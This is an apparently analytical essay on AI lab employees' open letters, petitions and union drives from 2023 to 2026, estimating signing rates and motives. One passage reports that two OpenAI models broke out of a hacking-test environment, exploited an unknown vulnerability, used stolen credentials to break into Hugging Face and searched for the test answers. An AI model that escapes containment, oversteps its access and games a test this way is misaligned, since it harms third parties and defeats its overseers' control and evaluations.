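None of the witnesses known to have signed said they did so because they wanted faster development. That is only weak evidence that nobody had this motive, because it would sound bad in a trial about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Even so, sworn testimony supports fear of collapse as a motive, and a specific deal with a deadline supports the financial motive. The evidence for speed is mainly what people knew about Altman when they asked for him back.

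### What a letter signed by almost everyone can show

Suppose each of OpenAI's 770 employees was either cautious, wanting development to go more slowly than Altman planned, or hasty, wanting it to go at least as fast. A mostly cautious workforce has 539 cautious employees (70%) and 231 hasty ones, and a mostly hasty workforce has the reverse. The number of signatures from each workforce depends on how likely each kind of employee is to sign.

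| Chance of signing | Signatures from a mostly cautious workforce | Signatures from a mostly hasty workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious 95%, hasty 98% | 738 | 748 |
| Cautious 20%, hasty 98% | 334 | 574 |

In the top row, both kinds of employee have strong reasons to sign, and two very different workforces produce almost the same total. The actual count of 747 is closer to the hasty workforce's total, but the difference is meaningless because the mostly cautious workforce would also produce 747 signatures if cautious employees signed 96.5% of the time instead of 95%. An observer who initially thinks an employee is equally likely to be cautious or hasty should lower the chance of caution only from 50% to about 49% after learning that the employee signed.

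The letter would be good evidence that staff wanted more speed only if most cautious employees would have refused to sign it. In that case, shown in the bottom row, a signature should lower the chance that the signer was cautious from 50% to about 17%. But 747 signatures would then imply that OpenAI had only about ten cautious employees, which is hard to believe of a company that had attracted people with a promise to develop AGI safely and had recently started an ambitious safety research programme.

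The few who did not sign offer a clue to how willing cautious employees were. Aschenbrenner named Jan Leike, who led superalignment with Sutskever, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy as the two most senior people who did not sign. Many safety researchers work on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. One OpenAI paper on the subject had nine authors still at the company, and an informal tally that week found that only five of them had signed, when about 700 of the 770 employees had.

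If all cautious employees had signed at that lower rate, they could have made up at most about a fifth of the staff. About 70 people had not yet signed. If all 70 were cautious, and four in nine cautious employees did not sign, there were about 160 cautious employees in total. This is the best argument for reading the letter as a sign of a workforce that wanted speed, but it rests on nine people who worked on one paper, and more signatures came in later. Safety researchers may also have known Sutskever better, or trusted the board more, than engineers who simply thought the company was releasing products too fast.

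Refusing to sign did not necessarily mean siding with the board either. Aschenbrenner said that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign, because it had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. The letter did ask for two new "lead independent directors", but it also suggested candidates, so his complaint was probably about who would choose them.

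By May 2024 the apparent unity had ended. Sutskever and Leike had left, and the superalignment team had broken up. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) contrasted that month's divisions with the "model of unity" six months before. People who disagreed about OpenAI's direction had been able to sign the same letter because signing it did not require them to settle that disagreement.

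### Would the same staff accept a costly slowdown?

A critic can grant all of this and still find the episode alarming, because staff can push a company toward speed without wanting speed. Every employee with a stake had agreed in writing that the mission came before the business. Yet when the board used its strongest power and the company's survival came into doubt, 97% of the staff told it to resign. As proof that the directors were unfit, they even cited the directors' remark that destroying the company might be consistent with the mission.

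Fear, money, loyalty and pressure were enough to make staff sign the letter, even if none of them wanted speed. A costly slowdown could bring back all four. A year's pause might stop the next share sale and let a rival take the lead, and executives who opposed the pause could start phoning their teams again. Employees who would never ask for faster development might still block anyone who tried to slow it at the company's expense.

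The board never asked staff to accept a slowdown or told them that safety was at stake. Employees might respond differently to a board that showed them a dangerous test result and proposed a six-month delay. But giving reasons would not remove the cost of a slowdown. The remark about the mission was the closest the directors came to telling staff that some things mattered more than the company, and staff reacted very badly to it.

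A better reply is that employees in 2023 feared OpenAI would cease to exist and its work would continue at Microsoft. A company that delays a model by six months still exists, and its safety researchers still have their jobs. In that case, Campbell's reason for signing would be a reason to support the delay. Fear of collapse, the motive best supported by the sworn testimony, would be much weaker unless the delay was long enough to drive researchers to a competitor.

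The financial pressure may also have been unusually strong, because the board acted only weeks before the share sale was due to close. If it had waited until January, employees would already have received their money. But OpenAI has sold shares so often since then that a board would struggle to find a time when no sale was approaching.

The managers' position also matters. In 2023 Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed, the interim chief executive it had appointed and most of the senior researchers all came to press for the same outcome. If Altman had proposed a slowdown, employees loyal to him would have had a reason to accept it, and the colleagues who made pleading phone calls might have made them in support of the slowdown.

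The critic's prediction is therefore most convincing when a board imposes a unilateral slowdown against its chief executive's wishes. Staff could then threaten to follow that executive to a rival that had not slowed down, much as they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The threat would be much weaker in a coordinated slowdown, because the rival would be slowing down too.

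## Does the July 2026 staff statement show that employees want a slower pace?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees published on 28 July 2026, calls for preparations for a coordinated slowdown, a much smaller request of colleagues than supporting a pause at their own company. It starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories argue that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time", but nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

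Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they want to be able to pause later, with support from a third party. The third party would have to verify that each company had slowed down and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

### A week after the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had broken out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They found a previously unknown vulnerability, got onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Altman said it was the first security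 breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios.

Some employees signed because of the break-in. On launch day, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories and their 70 comments to a GitHub page also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In one comment, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, calls the break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

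The idea of pacing predates the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the July statement, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1,100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). But alarm about the incident probably increased the number of signatures.

### What the signatories wanted

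Roughly ten of the 70 commenters want development to slow down now or soon. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, feared every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

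Other signatories were content with the current pace or doubtful about pacing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think capabilities were yet advancing dangerously fast. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and said it might never be necessary. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety research, not reducing research and development.

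Some of the doubters were senior staff or worked on policy. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, reassured followers who favour faster AI progress by promising to fight any permanent pause.

Only 6% of the launch-day signatories commented, and they probably felt more strongly than those who left just a name, so the share who wanted to slow down immediately may be even smaller among the rest. A signature shows that someone thought a slowdown might become necessary and wanted the world to be ready for it. It does not show that they wanted a slower pace, but it does show that they rejected the view that nobody should ever slow AI development on purpose.

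Several signatories also wanted others to see that they agreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, said that people at rival labs, and in China and the United States, can start to coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. An employee who privately worries about the pace has little reason to speak up if colleagues all seem happy with it, but has more reason after seeing a thousand names on the list.

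### Is the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to wipe out humanity, went through the statement clause by clause. Mowshowitz reproduces most of his criticism and answers it.

Soares welcomed the request and the frank passage about automated research, but thought the signatories had played down the danger. They open by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed", whereas Soares said that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because the public may take it to mean models that hack other companies, while a signatory may mean human extinction. He would have preferred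 the signatories to say plainly that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed that this sentence was better, but replied that the statement would have lost a lot of signatures if it had used the word "stop". He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. In his view, the drafters asked only for preparation, chose "pacing" over "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers, because anything stronger would have lost them people.

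He may well be right about tactics, since Washington could have more easily ignored a blunter text with 200 names. But the same choices make the statement a poorer measure of opinion. If the drafters picked words that both Clyde and Sawyer could sign, we cannot tell from the number of signatures how many employees think like Clyde. The 2023 letter had the same problem, although it was pressure to sign, rather than the wording, that brought together people who disagreed.

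### How many employees signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories on launch day: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. It had 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

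The best-known signing rates come from the AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces. On the evening of launch day, Trask counted the names on the website from each company and divided that count by the number of people LinkedIn showed as working there.

| Company | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
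| Google, with Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Both columns of raw numbers are rough. Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name, which could count twice anyone who had also left a comment. Any double counting makes little difference, because akrolsmir's slightly lower counts give rates of 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%. The LinkedIn headcounts could be further off, because some people list an employer they have left or work for only as contractors, and some employees have no profile. But even if LinkedIn overstated OpenAI's headcount by 50%, the true rate would be only 5%.

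The headcount of 10,219 used for Google must be roughly Google DeepMind's, because Google as a whole employs far more people. But the signatories include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The rate for DeepMind alone is therefore probably lower than 1.9%, and the rate for all of Google is a small fraction of 1%.

The rates also cover only the first day. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues put OpenAI's total at 394, which is 3.8% of its July headcount, or less if the company has grown since.

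More than 90% of lab employees did not sign the statement, but some of them may still want the tools to slow AI down. They may never have seen the statement, or may have meant to read it later. They may dislike petitions, distrust the US government or fear for their careers. Some may have agreed with Soares that it was too weak. The share of people who signed when asked also depends on how many the organisers approached. If they had reached only 1,000 of OpenAI's 10,473 employees by the first evening, about a third of those asked had signed, but if they had reached everyone, only about 3% had. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and noted that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

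The differences between companies are a little more informative than the rates. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's and about five times the rate of Google's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about the pace, or the organisers may have had more friends there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so his employees knew he would not object to their signing.

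### A harder demand drew 15 signatures

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the Superintelligence Statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists signed. Very few lab employees did. The Future of Life Institute found six current staff of Anthropic, four of OpenAI, five of Google DeepMind and none of Meta, and it found none of these companies' leaders.

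Trask counted 1,095 signatures for "Pacing the Frontier" from the same three companies, 73 times as many as for the call to ban superintelligence. The obvious explanation is that most employees who would support building a way to slow AI development would not support stopping it. A ban would end each company's main project, so employees who signed would be calling for the end of their own work, which someone like Sawyer or Hadfield could not honestly have done.

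The two statements differ in too many other ways for the ratio to measure this effect, though.

- Nine months had passed. In that time Anthropic had disclosed that Claude wrote most of its code, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Some people who would have refused in October 2025 might have signed the same text in July 2026.
- The drafters of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote it for lab employees. The Superintelligence Statement was a public appeal, and many employees may never have heard of it or thought that anyone wanted their names.
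- Executives approved of one and stayed away from the other.
- Employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously, and 267 of the first 1,134 did. This explains little of the gap, since the other 867 gave their names.

Management's approval can't fully explain why employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". Meta did not endorse the statement and declined to comment on it, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Even so, 62 of its employees signed it on the first day, whereas none had signed the harder statement. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, which may have made it easier for others.

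Fewer employees would probably support a ban, or even an immediate slowdown, than supported preparing for one. It is much less certain how sharply support falls as demands get stronger. To find out, someone would have to ask the same employees, privately and in the same week, about several demands of increasing strength.

### Beside the letter of 2023

OpenAI had roughly 14 times as many employees in July 2026 as in November 2023, but only about half as many signed the July 2026 statement as had signed the November 2023 letter. Differences between the two documents help to explain this.

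| | November 2023 letter | July 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Signing rate | 97% at OpenAI | 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, 1.9% at Google with DeepMind |
| Addressee | OpenAI's board | The US government |
| Threat | To resign and join Microsoft | None |
| Cost to signers | Small if the board gave way, large if it did not | Small |
| Agreement with management | With the executives, against the board | With the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, against Meta's chief executive |

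The signing rate is the most striking difference between 2023 and 2026, but the lower rate in 2026 does not mean that staff cared less about pacing than they had about Altman. In 2023, refusing to sign had become riskier than signing, whereas employees could ignore the 2026 statement without consequence. Each 2026 signature is therefore better evidence of what the signer believed, because fewer people had any other reason to sign.

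Employees gave up little by signing in 2026, partly because the statement did not commit them to any action, such as resigning, striking or refusing work, if Washington ignored the request. The 267 anonymous signatories presumably saw some risk in giving their names. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had signed, but the three did not blame the statement for their dismissal.

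Some critics were annoyed that the statement was addressed to a government. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whom The Next Web quotes in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. That is a fair criticism of Amodei, who can decide how fast Anthropic trains its next model, but the engineers who signed can't make that decision. They could still have addressed their own executives, as OpenAI's staff addressed their board in 2023, and asked them to delay a particular model. Instead, they asked a government for something that no company could provide alone.

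One reader commented on Mowshowitz's post that this choice would make the statement ineffective. The reader argued that open letters work when they pressure the signatories' own managers, and that even physicists who had built nuclear weapons and petitioned against them had little influence on politicians. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves and that a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

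### Did the signatories put pressure on their employers?

Employees who signed the statement are very unlikely to have changed management's position at Anthropic. Nearly eight weeks before the statement, the company had already asked for a coordinated way to pause. Its chief executive and several co-founders signed the statement, and the company endorsed it on the day it was published.

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. It too endorsed the statement on launch day, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Management may have welcomed a chance to have staff repeat what it already thought, or it may have seen that hundreds of employees were going to sign something and tried to make the text milder. Soares assumed that each company's communications team had fought over the wording, which fits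 the second explanation, but he was guessing. Altman had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, though he didn't say when those talks began. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions, and the second would mean staff had moved the company a little toward caution.

Meta's 62 signatories are the clearest example of staff publicly asking for more caution than their chief executive wanted. On the day they signed, Mark Zuckerberg told the *New York Times* that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values" and complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". But Meta employs tens of thousands of people, and the 62 made no threat, so they could not force him to act.

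The statement would become more useful to staff if managers later went back on it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can now quote their own leaders when they object to the pace. An executive who has signed a public warning about racing will find it awkward to punish an employee for repeating it.

### What has happened to the request

When the statement appeared, the US government was already delaying individual models. According to Nolan, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. The signatories described their request as "building on" this kind of monitoring. But the administration had argued that international rules would handicap the United States against China, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.

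The companies moved first towards a slower pace, at least in their public statements. In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, but it released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, that month. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

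The July statement may have made it easier for rival chief executives to agree in public, but other events happened closer to that agreement. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, write that the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology. They add that the leading labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked, and that the executives' proposals depend on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on regulation. The staff had taken the same position in July.

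The White House was less willing. It completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss pacing at AI talks planned for September. Later in September, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted his position even with that of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

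The administration did reach a voluntary accord with six companies in September, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In December the task force and the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board-level review (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

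External auditors could eventually help verify a slowdown, because they would see what a company was training. But none of the five commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models, and none involves another country, so they do not address the signatories' request for an international effort.

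## What else have lab employees organised for?

"Pacing the Frontier" was unusual because it concerned the speed of AI development. Lab employees have more often organised over military contracts, their freedom to warn the public about risks, and their own jobs. Most of those campaigns opposed something managers were doing, and few clearly succeeded.

### Military contracts

The 2018 protest against Project Maven is still the clearest success. The Pentagon wanted to use Google's machine learning to help analyse drone footage. Employees circulated a letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and created an online group to discuss further protests, according to IPS Journal. About 3,000 people signed the letter, or about 3.5% of the 85,000 then working for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI Principles. In these it promised not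 to develop technology designed to cause harm or to enable surveillance that violated international norms, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Google dropped the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and a year later was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work.

Those talks took place during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’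 with Anthropic*).

By the evening of 26 February 2026, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Two days later the counts were 573 and 93 (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026), and the total eventually reached almost 1,000. About half of the early signatories withheld their names. The organisers worked for neither company, but all the signatories were verified as current employees.

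Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000, so about 0.3% of Alphabet's employees and 1% of OpenAI's had signed on 28 February. Alphabet's rate is a poor guide to the rate among AI researchers, because most of its employees do not build AI models. But even if every Google signatory had worked at Google DeepMind, which had about 10,000 people on LinkedIn that summer, the rate there would have been under 6%.

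The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a tactic that could work only if neither knew the other's position. A company that refused alone would lose the contract to a rival. The July signatories later described much the same problem.

Altman told OpenAI's staff on the Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He may have already intended to do so, or the letter may have encouraged him. The Decoder reported that more than 100 AI employees at Google made the same demand in a separate letter to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

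*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early May Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar contracts. Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. This is a discouraging precedent for a shared slowdown among rival labs, although here a powerful customer was punishing the company that refused.

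Google's staff had made one more attempt in late April, just before the company signed. More than 600 of them, including directors and vice presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject all classified work, not just surveillance and autonomous weapons. They saw no other way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with such harms, presumably because they doubted that anyone at Google could check what the military did with Gemini on a classified network.

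*Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Google's managers had themselves proposed contract language to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without humans "in the loop", while the Pentagon preferred to allow "all lawful uses". Within days Google had accepted much the same wording the Pentagon preferred. The signatories had asked for more than their managers wanted, and critics of the final deal thought it contained few enforceable limits.

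Several factors may explain why the 2026 letters failed where the Maven protest had succeeded. A much smaller share of Google's staff signed, about 0.3% in April 2026 compared with 3.5% in 2018. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Google also had more to lose by refusing, because its main rivals were taking the same work.

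The February military letter and the July pacing statement also drew different responses at Google and OpenAI. At Google, 573 people had signed the letter after two days, but about 200 signed the statement on its first day. The corresponding numbers at OpenAI were 93 and 350. The reversal may not reflect a difference in what staff care about, because the statement was aimed at people who work on frontier AI, a small part of Google's workforce, and OpenAI's management had endorsed it. Still, a company's record on one kind of safety is a poor guide to how many of its staff will sign for another.

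### The union drive at Google DeepMind

After the Pentagon deal, some of DeepMind's UK staff went from writing letters to seeking union recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. CWU members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only existing union members voted, so we can't infer from the result what most of the staff thought.

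Besides the ethics body and the weapons pledge, the organisers wanted to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI and to give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. On 19 May management rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

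At the start of December 2026, DeepMind's London staff expected to vote soon on union representation. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the unions would represent about 1,200 employees if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote. If exactly half did, 301 yes votes would be enough, about a quarter of those employees.

It is less clear what the unions could do with a victory. DeepMind argues that staff may negotiate over issues such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. In May its spokesperson had also described the request as being to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). If DeepMind is right, a recognised union would have no legal right to bargain over a Pentagon contract, let alone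 over when to train the next model.

A union could still make such decisions harder to sustain. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had always come from making controversial projects too expensive to continue. The CWU said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A long research strike would slow frontier development even if the strikers cared only about weapons, but the slowdown would end once they reached a deal.

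DeepMind's researchers seem to have more leverage than most of Google's employees. Staff told Steinhorn that the lab worries about losing people and has not laid anyone off in years, whereas Google as a whole has cut jobs. They wanted to unionise before the company could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable.

One resignation has helped the organisers. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over the company's current military contracts, not over "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". She also published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from criticising DeepMind.

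*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion about the clause, with some comparing it to George Orwell's *1984*. One thought it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts, which Steinhorn attributes to Liguori's public campaign. That would be a bigger concession than Google made in response to the April letter from over 600 employees, though it would also cost the company much less than giving up a Pentagon contract.

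Another union, Prospect, is recruiting more widely. A UK law that took effect on 30 October gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let Prospect speak to its roughly 7,000 UK employees. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. These are conventional union aims, and none directly concerns the pace of frontier research.

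A US union might have different priorities. One DeepMind organiser thought people in the United States worried more about existential risk from AI than about military contracts, and that this concern might be enough to start a union movement there. This is one person's impression from London, but it fits the high number of OpenAI signatures in July.

### Disclosure and regulation

Campaigns about disclosure and regulation have depended much more on former employees. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk, Platformer reported. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism, to create an anonymous way to report risks to boards and regulators, and not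 to punish employees who went public when other routes failed.

Only five of the 13 signatories were current employees, one at DeepMind and four at OpenAI, who all stayed anonymous. OpenAI then had well over 1,000 staff, so less than 0.4% of them signed. The company replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

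Three months later, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, to be able to shut their models down, and to protect whistleblowers. Because the total combines current and former employees, it can't be used to work out what share of any company's staff signed.

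OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so current employees of those companies who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Anthropic's staff took less of a risk, because their company had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It protects lab employees who report catastrophic risks, which is part of what the Right to Warn signatories had wanted.

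In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the business. They said OpenAI had recruited people by pointing to that structure, and that removing it would betray the mission. One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, had signed the 2023 letter demanding that the nonprofit's board resign. The two positions are consistent if she objected to those directors' decision and not to having a nonprofit board.

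Former employees also joined a letter asking California's attorney general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would grow as the business succeeded, and the group behind the letter pointed out that none of its ex-OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic, as Goldman reported. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all, citing talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike the attorneys general, the former employees had no legal authority over the restructuring, so they probably mattered most as sources of evidence and publicity.

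Former staff are not exercising collective employee power as defined here, because they cannot threaten to stop work. Their opinions also may not reflect those of current staff, since some left because they disagreed with the company. Four of the twelve who filed the brief (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had also signed "Right to Warn", so the two documents represent at most 21 different people.

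### Jobs and working conditions

Petitions about employees' own working conditions have drawn more signatures. In May 2026, Meta's staff began a petition against a programme that records their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 people signed it. The pacing statement had 62 signatures on its first day. Meta partly gave way by letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Google, more than 4,500 workers signed a petition for protection from layoffs in July (TechSpot, *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, 2026), over seven times the number who wrote to Pichai about the Pentagon.

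Far more people could sensibly sign a petition about layoffs than one about frontier research, so the ratios overstate the difference in concern. They still suggest that a union covering a whole technology company would spend much of its effort on job security. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that his union wanted an understanding about jobs before making "more powerful demands".

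Freedman also objected to speed, saying that leadership had replaced a culture of careful engineering with the instruction to "ship it now". An engineer with that complaint might well welcome longer testing before a release, even without any opinion about superintelligence.

Amazon employees addressed the pace of AI development more directly. In a November 2025 open letter, more than 1,000 of them warned that the company's "warp-speed" approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). But their main demands were for clean energy, a say for employees in how Amazon uses AI, and no use of AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They did not ask Amazon to delay a particular model.

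### Have staff organised for speed?

The nearest equivalent on the other side is a Microsoft-led letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting such models over safety concerns. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. Because the signatories were companies, the letter shows what managers wanted but not how many of their staff agreed.

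Some researchers have left an employer because it moved too slowly. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas quit Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built, and founded Character.AI to release one themselves. They acted on their own and did not threaten a mass departure. Departures like theirs can still put pressure on managers, who may release products sooner to keep other researchers from leaving.

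The November 2023 letter remains the best candidate for a collective action that favoured speed, although its signatories did not mention speed. But employees who want faster releases seldom need a public campaign. They can argue for an earlier date in planning meetings, which reporters don't see, with managers who already want to beat a rival.

### The pattern, and who writes open letters

The table compares the main actions over military use, disclosure and regulation.

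| Action | Signatories and share of staff | Demand and addressee | Risk to signatories | Management's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, April 2018 | About 3,000 current Google staff (3.5%) | End the contract; Google's chief executive | Moderate; open criticism of their employer | Defended the contract at first | Google let it expire |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 5 current and 8 former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind (under 0.4% of OpenAI's current staff) | Freedom to report risks; AI companies | High for current OpenAI staff, who all stayed anonymous | OpenAI pointed to existing channels | Partial protection under a 2025 California law |
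| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | More than 100 current and former staff of five labs (share unknown) | Sign the bill; California's governor | Higher where the employer opposed the bill | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic mildly in favour | Veto |
| Court brief, April 2025 | 12 former OpenAI staff, no current staff | Keep nonprofit control; a federal court | No job at OpenAI to lose | OpenAI was planning to end that control | OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 |
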